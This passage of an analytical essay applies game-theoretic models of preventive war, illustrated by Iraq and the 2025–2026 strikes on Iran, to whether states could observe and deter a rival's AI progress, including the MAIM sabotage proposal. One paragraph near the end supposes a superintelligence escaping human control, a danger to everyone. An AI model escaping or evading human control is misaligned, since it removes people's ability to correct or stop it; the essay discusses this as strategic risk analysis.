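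After the raid, Iraq learned to build where its enemies could not see. In 1991 American aircraft missed some nuclear facilities because the United States did not know they existed. The models leave out this effect. Debs and Monteiro assume that a state is as likely to detect the next attempt after a strike as it was before. If a strike makes the next program harder to detect, it is worth less than the delay it causes would suggest, and the next decision will rest on worse information.

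### Iraq, 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the best example of a mistaken strike. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its weapons programs and, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgment. After the war, investigators found that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

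Debs and Monteiro use the Iraq War as their main illustration. In their account, the Bush administration feared that Iraq might be arming, or might do so later, without being caught in time. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had made officials less willing to accept that risk. Because Iraq had hidden a large program before 1991, failing to find one now did little to reassure them. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

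Rumsfeld's phrase is wrong as a general claim, but it is nearly right when a search is as poor as the one in the earlier example, where spies would detect only one program in ten. American knowledge of Iraq's programs was similarly poor between 1998, when inspectors left the country, and late 2002.

Models of preventive war poorly describe the last months before the invasion of Iraq. Inspectors returned in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. A government that revised its beliefs as the models assume should have become much less suspicious of a nuclear program, but the invasion began less than two weeks after his report.

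Saddam's behavior made the reports harder to interpret. Iraq let inspectors into the sites they asked to see, but its declaration of past weapons work left many old questions unanswered, and Iraqi scientists were reluctant to speak in private. In January, Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, said that Iraq did not appear to have genuinely accepted the disarmament demanded of it. American investigators who questioned Saddam after his capture concluded that he had wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he still had such weapons.

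That fits Jelnov and colleagues' explanation of Saddam's conduct. But in their model, the suspected state makes a single choice between opening its sites and keeping them closed. Saddam opened most of his sites and still failed to convince Washington, which suggests that the hard part was proving that nothing remained in the others.

David Lake, who published a response to Debs and Monteiro, gives much more weight to bad judgment than they do. In an earlier article, *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, he argues that leaders on both sides of the Iraq War held on to what they already believed. American officials looked for evidence that the program existed, while Saddam doubted that the United States would march on Baghdad, even as its army gathered on his border. Saddam was also addressing several audiences at once, including Iran and his enemies at home, so a message meant to deter one of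 them alarmed another. The Bush administration gave little thought to what it would cost to govern Iraq after winning.

Lake's last point fits the models, since the strike threshold implies that an administration that underestimates C will attack on weaker evidence. His claim about fixed beliefs is a more serious challenge to them. If officials were certain of a program, the detection probability did not affect their decision, and better intelligence would not have prevented the war. Washington's reaction to the inspections supports this claim.

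Debs and Monteiro's best answer is still that the administration feared a later program, which even a clean report in March 2003 could not rule out. In their model, this fear would lead to war only if the opportunity to attack was closing, and in 2003 it may have been. The United States had moved a large invasion force to the Gulf, could not keep it there indefinitely, and thought international support for sanctions was fading. But if the closing opportunity decided the matter, the war depended less on what American intelligence knew about Iraq's existing program.

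### Iran, 2025 and 2026

For two decades Iran's program followed the pattern of rising and falling alarm that Bas and Coe describe. Between 2003 and early 2005, American and Israeli analysts seem to have thought a weapon might be less than four years away. The United States then pushed its estimate out to 2010 at the earliest. In 2007 its intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had stopped work on weapons in 2003, although it kept enriching uranium.

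Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power plants generally use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. In May 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the agency's measure, this was enough for nine bombs if Iran enriched it further. That would take little time because most of the enrichment work was already done.

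Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants, so foreign governments knew the size of its enriched uranium stockpile fairly precisely. They knew less about the rest of the program. Iran had removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022, and the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran had made.

There was also no proof that Iran had decided to build a weapon. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. CNN reported in June that US analysts thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a bomb and deliver it to a target.

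Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had begun taking steps to turn the uranium into weapons and could have one within a year, perhaps within months. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a few days later that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. President Trump dismissed Gabbard's assessment and said Iran had been very close. On June 22, American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

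The dispute was therefore more about whether Iran would decide to build a bomb, and how quickly it could do so, than about a facility it might be hiding. Debs and Monteiro's result that visible programs never start does not fit Iran, which built most of the capability to make a weapon in view of inspectors and under repeated threats. Iran may have thought that stopping short of a bomb would keep it safe, or that its enemies would expect a war to do them too much harm.

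If so, the second belief had become less reliable. During 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and destroyed much of Iran's air defense. This reduced the harm Israel could expect from a war and so lowered the strike threshold. In 2012 Fuhrmann had thought an attack on Iran was much less likely to succeed than the strikes on Iraq and Syria, because Iran had many sites and no single point of failure. In 2025 the attackers dealt with this by hitting many sites over 12 days and killing nuclear scientists.

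Trump said that the American strikes had obliterated the enrichment plants. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at only a few months. The CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild the main facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Nobody outside Iran could check what had happened to the uranium. The IAEA now estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms on the day of the Israeli attack. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July and did not let inspectors return to the bombed enrichment sites. In November the IAEA reported that it had lost track of the material.

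The strikes had damaged the program and removed the best source of information about what was left. In June, the states monitoring the program had known the size of the stockpile almost to the kilogram, but by the end of the year they depended on spies and satellites.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed Khamenei. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days earlier. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program and was developing missiles that could threaten Europe and eventually the United States. He also urged Iranians to take over their government. Just before the attack, the IAEA had reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium or how much it still held.

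The United States still had some intelligence on Iran's nuclear program during the eight months without reliable inspections, though those months look like a run of null reports in Bas and Coe's model. In a written statement to the Senate in March 2026, Gabbard said that Iran had made no effort since the 2025 strikes to rebuild its ability to enrich. This makes it hard to explain the second attack by fear of the nuclear program alone. Iran's missiles, its killing of protesters that January, and the chance to bring down a weakened enemy gave the attackers other reasons, which their public statements mixed with the nuclear one.

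The second war also had worse consequences than the first. Fuhrmann had warned in 2012 that Iran might respond to an attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil. Iran did not do so in 2025, which may have made another attack look less risky than it was. In March 2026 Iranian attacks and threats stopped most shipping through the strait. The IAEA was relying on satellite images, which showed new damage to the entrances of the underground plant at Natanz but could not show whether the uranium was still where inspectors had last seen it before the June 2025 war.

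## What can be seen of a rival's AI program

Before Israel attacked in June 2025, foreign governments knew the size of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile almost to the kilogram. No government has a comparable figure for a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI), yet some strategists expect states to fear that progress much as they fear nuclear programs. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might invent weapons that defeat even nuclear deterrence. A state that took this danger seriously would have to judge from indirect signs how close its rivals were.

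Those signs come from the way developers make an AI model, a program that answers questions, writes software or does research. They first pretrain the model by training it to predict the text in a huge collection of writing. They then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Both stages need large numbers of specialized chips, which developers keep in data centers. The result also depends on algorithms, the methods that determine how much a model learns from a given amount of computation.

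### Buildings, power and chips

Data centers are the easiest part of an AI program to find. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment. Analysts can use the power supply to estimate roughly how many chips could be running inside.

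It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. The same data center can train a new model, run thousands of small experiments or answer customers' questions, and these uses look much alike from outside.

Spending gives some further detail about a program. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the computing bill of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Such totals show how much a developer can attempt, but not how much of the money goes into research. A secret state program would publish no accounts. Chip sales can also mislead, because some chips are smuggled into China.

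Computing capacity is also a poor guide to how far ahead a country is. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much capacity as China, but that its leading laboratories are only six to nine months ahead.

### Why counting chips misleads

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including some among the most capable anywhere. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the amount of computation used in training. Laboratories usually keep that amount secret for competitive reasons. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold to define which models are advanced enough to regulate.

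Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the low figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by saying that better algorithms have produced most of the recent growth in what models can do. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year, a model that needed 90,000 chips would need 30,000 a year later and 10,000 the year after that. Outsiders overestimated Anthropic's computation because they assumed that strong models require enormous training runs. An analyst who makes the same assumption when counting a rival's chips will underestimate the rival's models.

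In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan still calls computing capacity perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments and reinforcement learning. Many better algorithms also bring major gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves a tenth of the effort in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A state with no large data centers is therefore unlikely to reach the frontier of AI by itself. A state watching its rivals can use their computing capacity to rule some of them out, but not to tell how far the others have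 got.

Reinforcement learning makes the estimate even harder. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing rules on the assumption that progress came from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Figures for four models from OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, support his warning. They come from Kaplan's article, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Anthropic's own capability index combines the results of many tests.

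| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A spy who stole only the pretraining figures for GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 would have ranked the finished models wrongly. GPT-4o and o1 were equally good after pretraining, but their final scores differed by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but finished well behind o3.

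### Released models and hidden ones

Released models are the most reliable sign of a rival's progress because anyone can test them. A released model proves that the rival can build something at least that capable, but the developer decides what to release and when.

The gap between released and unreleased models seems to have grown. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A hidden model's results sometimes become public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

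Kaplan's article compared Anthropic's released and unreleased models on the company's own index. The best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Unreleased models scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Outsiders knew none of this until December, when the company chose to publish it.

OpenAI had made a similar disclosure two weeks earlier, publishing the pretraining loss of 13 models, all measured on the same private sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen seven times faster since about February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement on capability tests sped up much less, and researchers disagree about why.

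Uncertainty remains even with access to a laboratory. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees at Anthropic to examine whether AI was speeding up research there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method of analysis.

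The public saw little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even the people who saw the removed material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

Anthropic itself was unsure how much AI had sped up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but said in the private version of the same report that a doubling was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a laboratory and the reviewers it invited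 can't settle such a question, a foreign intelligence service probably can't either.

### Researchers, leaks and theft

A rival's hiring and publications show what it is working on, and a sudden stop in publication can be just as informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the United States must be building a bomb. He could infer that a program existed, but not how far it had advanced. Hiring may become a weaker sign as AI does more of the research. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI, so a laboratory can now accelerate without adding many people.

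Leaks and theft come closest to giving a watching state the information it needs. Mills's report rested on more than two dozen sources, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably find some of the same people. But "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and insiders may exaggerate to slow development down or to impress investors.

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), judges that China can observe American AI programs more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is lax and China's government can watch its own researchers much more closely. Chinese companies partly offset this advantage by releasing many models that anyone can download and study.

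### How far China is behind the United States

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models come in two forms, which seemed to disagree in late 2026. Measured in months, the gap looked stable or growing. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months. Wang gave a range of six to nine months in mid-November. Later that month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

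ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese AI at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year before. By October, a Chinese state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent.

A figure in months usually comes from finding when an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model. A figure in percent compares the best scores from each country at the same time. Bloomberg's appears to use LiveBench, a public ranking based on test questions. The percentage gap shrinks as models approach a perfect score. If the best American model gets 97 of 100 questions right and the best Chinese model gets 94, the gap is only about 3 percent, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes.

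Both methods depend on models that outsiders can test, so they leave out whatever each side is holding back. Anthropic's best unreleased model was 6.9 points ahead of its best released one on the company's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives several growth rates that Anthropic had estimated for that index. The gap equals more than five months of progress at the older rate of about 15.5 points a year, but only about five weeks at the fastest rate of 67.4 points a year. The true American lead could therefore be several months longer than the published one, or only slightly longer. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models.

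A small gap may also give a false impression of what China could do alone. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities that China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it gets from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Copying can keep a country close behind the leader but will not take it past. A state that worries about being overtaken should therefore care more about what its rival develops independently.

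### Can sabotage deter a program that is hard to see?

Arnold criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. He argues that the threat can work only if each side can tell when the other is getting close. A false alarm could start a needless conflict. For example, if China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might conclude that it was racing ahead and order sabotage. A missed breakthrough, such as a powerful new design for AI models, could let the rival win before anyone responded. Each side might also strike first because it feared that the other would misjudge its progress and attack.

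Hendrycks, who co-wrote the original MAIM proposal, and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger but doesn't show that MAIM would work, because a state that cannot see its rival's progress does not know when to carry out its threat.

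Arnold also objects that chips, computing capacity and data centers are the wrong things to watch, or at least not enough. He would add algorithms, model designs, more efficient ways of learning from data, skilled people and energy. His main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with far less equipment than American companies used for comparable models, and credited better algorithms among other things. But DeepSeek had openly described its earlier models and methods during 2024, so the surprise was partly due to inattention, which weakens the example a little.

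Hendrycks and Khoja propose watching instead for "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement. This is a better target than a number of chips because it is closer to the danger, but it would still be hard for intelligence services to detect. It would take place in software, in data centers where AI already helps with research every day, and the change from helping to working alone may be gradual.

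Arnold fears that a breakthrough could be over before spies understood it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. But that time is enough only if rivals notice that recursion has started. The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining began around February 2026, and the public learned of it in November. Foreign governments may have known sooner, but if they learned of a six-month recursion after a similar delay, it would be over before they could react.

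Arnold also objects that there are too many places to watch. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some with several sites. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of strong Chinese developers and notes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about the size of data centers is a fair answer as long as the best models need the biggest data centers. Anthropic's figures for 2026 weaken that answer, because a leading model that needs less computation could be produced at more sites.

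Arnold argues that spying is itself provocative. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal the methods behind it, and the rival has good reason to spread false information that makes its program look less advanced than it is. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies will spy on AI laboratories whatever doctrine their governments adopt. They are surely right, but they have no answer to the problem that stealing a rival's methods also speeds up the thief's own program.

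The proposal's best response to false alarms is to limit the harm a mistake would do. A state would begin with minor disruption of its rival's program and go further only if the rival carried on, so an error might ruin an experiment rather than start a war. This would not help with missed breakthroughs, for which the proposal relies on future inspections and technical checks. Those would directly show more of the program but would need the rival's cooperation.

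### No equivalent of a nuclear test

A nuclear test shows everyone that a program has succeeded, and a stock of enriched uranium gives warning before that. AI has no equivalent of either. The nearest substitute seems to be a limit on computation, but Anthropic has built leading models with less computation than the best-known limit. Test scores are no better a guide. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which one more point always means the same improvement, the way one more degree always means the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, a watching state can see that a rival's scores are rising but not how much further they have to go.

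OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories use pretraining loss as one basis for common limits on development. Kaplan objected that this measure doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, and that a developer could make its loss look worse with little harm to its business, since customers don't pay for that number. Outsiders also can't compare companies' figures, because each company uses its own sample of text. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, has a loss of 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2 has one of 0.237, but the difference doesn't show which model is better.

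The share of a laboratory's research done by AI may be the most relevant measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this figure, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing capacity. But only insiders can collect such data, and no two governments have agreed on what level would be alarming.

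Even with a perfect measure of a rival's models, a state would not know how close the rival was to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Nobody knows what level of AI would provide one. The lead also depends on both sides' progress, so the same model might be overwhelming one year and ordinary the next, whereas a state's first nuclear bomb works whether or not its enemies have bombs too. The state would therefore have to judge its own program as well as its rival's, and its own laboratories may not be sure how far they have got.

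## Whether hidden AI progress creates the same trap

In several of the nuclear cases, a state could not be sure its rival had a program at all. AI is different because hardly anyone hides that they are working on it.

### A race in the open

American companies and some Chinese ones say openly that they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that AGI is the company's destination. Other states can therefore learn that such programs exist without using spies.

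A rival can hide which stage its AI program has reached, so Bas and Coe's game fits AI better than Debs and Monteiro's. AI helps people with their research at the early stage and does the research alone at the advanced stage, which Hendrycks and Khoja call intelligence recursion. The program succeeds when it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

Two of Bas and Coe's assumptions fit AI badly. They assume that everyone can see when a program succeeds, but AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test, so a year without news is less reassuring. They also assume that the watching state knows how likely a program is to complete each step in a given year. Analysts could estimate this for later nuclear programs from how long earlier ones took, but nobody has built a superintelligence before.

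The decision whether to let AI research run without people does remain hidden, because a company or government can make it inside data centers that already exist. Iran is a closer parallel here than Iraq, because the main dispute over Iran was whether it would take the last steps toward a nuclear weapon.

China's aims are unclear in much the same way. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. A shortage of chips may explain this just as well as a lack of interest. Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's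 Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts. If a shortage is the reason, China's restraint so far is weak evidence of what it would do with more chips.

### What a rival's success would cost

The effect of arming, E, is fairly easy to imagine for a nuclear weapon, but for AI it is the most disputed quantity in the argument.

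Hendrycks and Khoja think sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers would give a state an enormous advantage, because it could develop missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone could respond. They think this speed would matter more than any single weapon. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either superpower could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state whose AI did its own research could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close.

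That answer depends on two conditions, which Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats separately. One is whether progress leads to superintelligence or stays uneven, with AI excellent at mathematics and programming but poor at judgment. The other is how easily rivals can catch up, for example by stealing a model or training their own on its answers. A narrow lead is most dangerous if progress leads to superintelligence and copying is hard.

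Even then, the leader would have to turn intelligence into power, which CNAS points out would not happen automatically. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a reasonable cost, and it might sometimes fail. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes the present American lead as militarily meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb AI. This argument is convincing for today's models but less so for an AI that could speed up the design and testing of weapons, although someone would still have to build them.

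Other doubts concern nuclear deterrence. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* concludes that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten the existence of the United States, because the American nuclear arsenal would still deter an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that superintelligence might defeat deterrence, perhaps by making missile defenses work or finding hidden submarines. Fearon addresses this fear in an essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), where, according to Rendall and colleagues, he expects states to have countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

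Nobody can settle this by experiment, but it hardly matters who is right for predicting an attack, because a government acts on the E it believes in. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could make a state quick to shoot in a crisis.

If a superintelligence escaped human control, both states would lose, and so would everyone else. The nuclear models don't include this danger, because in them the suspected state gains what the watching state loses. With AI, a watching state might have reason to attack even a rival whose intentions it trusted, since that rival could still lose control of what it had built. The same danger gives the rival a reason to hold back, but only if its leaders believe in it. If they don't, the watching state may see a reckless gamble with its own survival in a program they consider ordinary research.

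### What an attack would cost when the rival has nuclear weapons

Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The leading AI programs belong to the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

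The nearest precedent is from 1969, when China had only a small nuclear arsenal and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking its nuclear sites but did not. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but the circumstances were very different, because a war was already under way and neither the UAE nor Bahrain had nuclear weapons.

The cost of an attack, C, has to include the risk of escalation. On the earlier scale, where each period's prize is worth 1, suppose a covert operation costs 0.05 by itself and has a one in twenty chance of starting a war that destroys one period's prize. Its expected cost is 0.05 plus 0.05, or 0.1. If the chance of war were one in four, the expected cost would be 0.3. Most of C is therefore a guess about how the rival would react, so two advisers who agree about everything else could still disagree about whether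 to attack.

### How long an attack would hold a program back

A strike on a reactor destroys something that takes years to replace, but an attack on a data center mainly destroys chips. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy, and the people who developed it still know the methods behind it.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of superintelligence, expects sabotage to slow an AI program but not stop it (*Refining MAIM*, 2025). A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier copy of the model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the policy exercises he has seen, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed but continued.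 He admits that this is a small sample, and governments may act differently from players in an exercise.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the most advanced work is more vulnerable than that, because powerful states could delay the supply of the best chips by months or years.

Better algorithms would shorten the delay. Suppose again that they cut the computation needed for a given result by two thirds every year. A state that lost half its chips could then do the same work as before on the remaining half after about eight months. If it lost nine tenths, it would need about two years. The real delay might be longer, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms.

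In a race, however, even a short delay can be valuable if the attacker can use it to win. A strike that delayed an Iraqi bomb by a year left Israel facing the same bomb a year later, but a state that is six months behind in AI and sets its rival back a year comes out six months ahead. Because the delay could let the attacker win, the victim would see the attack as a bid for dominance, whatever reason the attacker gave.

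### The strike threshold for AI

The earlier models show how these guesses combine. Suppose that the watching state would lose 0.8 if its rival succeeded (E = 0.8), and that an attack would stop the program for good. If the state would lose 0.6 by attacking openly, an open attack makes sense only if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival is about to succeed. If it would lose 0.1 through a covert operation, the threshold is 12.5 percent.

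The lower threshold allows many more mistakes. A state that attacked as soon as its confidence reached 75 percent would be wrong one time in four, while one that attacked at 12.5 percent would be wrong seven times in eight. "Wrong" here means that the rival's AI program was not close to success, since everyone already knows the program exists. These mistaken attacks would therefore resemble the premature wars in Bas and Coe's model more than the invasion of Iraq.

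But covert operations probably delay a program less than open attacks do. If an attack prevents only part of the loss, the threshold is C divided by that part of E:

| Share of the loss that the attack prevents | Open attack (C = 0.6) | Covert operation (C = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 12.5% |
| Half | not worth it | 25% |
| A quarter | not worth it | 50% |
| A tenth | not worth it | not worth it |

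Doubt about whether a lead would be decisive works the same way. A state that thinks a lead has a 50% chance of being decisive should cut E to 0.4, which moves the state from the first row of the table to the second. It would then never launch the open attack, even if it were certain of its rival's progress, but it might still try sabotage.

The low thresholds are therefore reliable only if the estimates behind them are accurate. A government that overrates its own saboteurs, or underrates the chance that its rival will find out and retaliate, will attack on too little evidence. Agencies that carry out covert operations have some incentive to make both mistakes.

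The threshold for an open attack may also be lower than 75 percent. In the original game, the watching state keeps all the savings from peace, but two states of similar strength would divide them. If the watching state kept half, it would give up only 0.3 by attacking, and its threshold would fall to 37.5 percent.

Because the watching state can't see what stage the rival's program has reached, it also has to decide again every year whether to attack. Suppose that peace is worth 1 a year to it, that a rival's decisive advantage would leave it with 0.2 a year, and that next year's payoffs are worth 0.9 of this year's. If an attack would reduce its payoff by 0.1 in every later year, then under Bas and Coe's condition it should attack once the rival's chance of success in the coming year is above 1.6 percent. If an attack would reduce its payoff by 0.6 a year, it should wait until that chance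 is above 33 percent. With stakes this high, a state would tolerate very little risk before attacking if the attack were effective and did it little harm.

Debs and Monteiro's formulas apply to the one decision that stays hidden, whether to let AI research run by itself. If doing so costs the rival 0.05 and the watching state would detect it half the time, cutting C from 0.6 to 0.1 makes an attack much more tempting. That lowers the chance that the rival lets the research run by itself from 86 to 22 percent, but raises the share of attacks that are mistaken from 13 to 77 percent.

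### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (Google's former chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in their March 2025 paper, "Superintelligence Strategy". They start from the prediction, as Delaney restates it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that great powers will fear for their survival if one rival alone develops superintelligence, and will use force to prevent it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the current situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

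They also propose a way to make the danger more orderly. Besides escalating gradually and working toward inspections, states would discuss which kinds of AI development they could not accept, and would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals became alarmed.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program rather than to Cold War nuclear deterrence. MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack. They made the comparison in September 2025, between the two attacks on Iran. It looks worse now, because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the first attack and a larger war followed within nine months.

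MIRI accepts the prediction but doubts that the threats would deter anyone. It tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point beyond which a state threatens to act. Two concern whether the threat is believable, and two how the other side weighs its choices.

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, since a state that has crossed it may be close to a decisive advantage. A state could also easily approach the line in steps so small that none would clearly justify an attack. An earlier line is hard to draw, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, and developers can't predict how good their next model will be.

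Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still be useful. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential services with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that courts enforce vague standards, such as laws that require people to act "reasonably".

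These examples help less than they seem to. Everyone notices a nationwide blackout, and a government that caused it knows what it did. But a government whose companies' AI does slightly more of the research each month may not know that it has crossed a line. Courts can apply a vague standard because both sides accept their ruling on what happened, but the United States and China have no judge whose ruling both accept.

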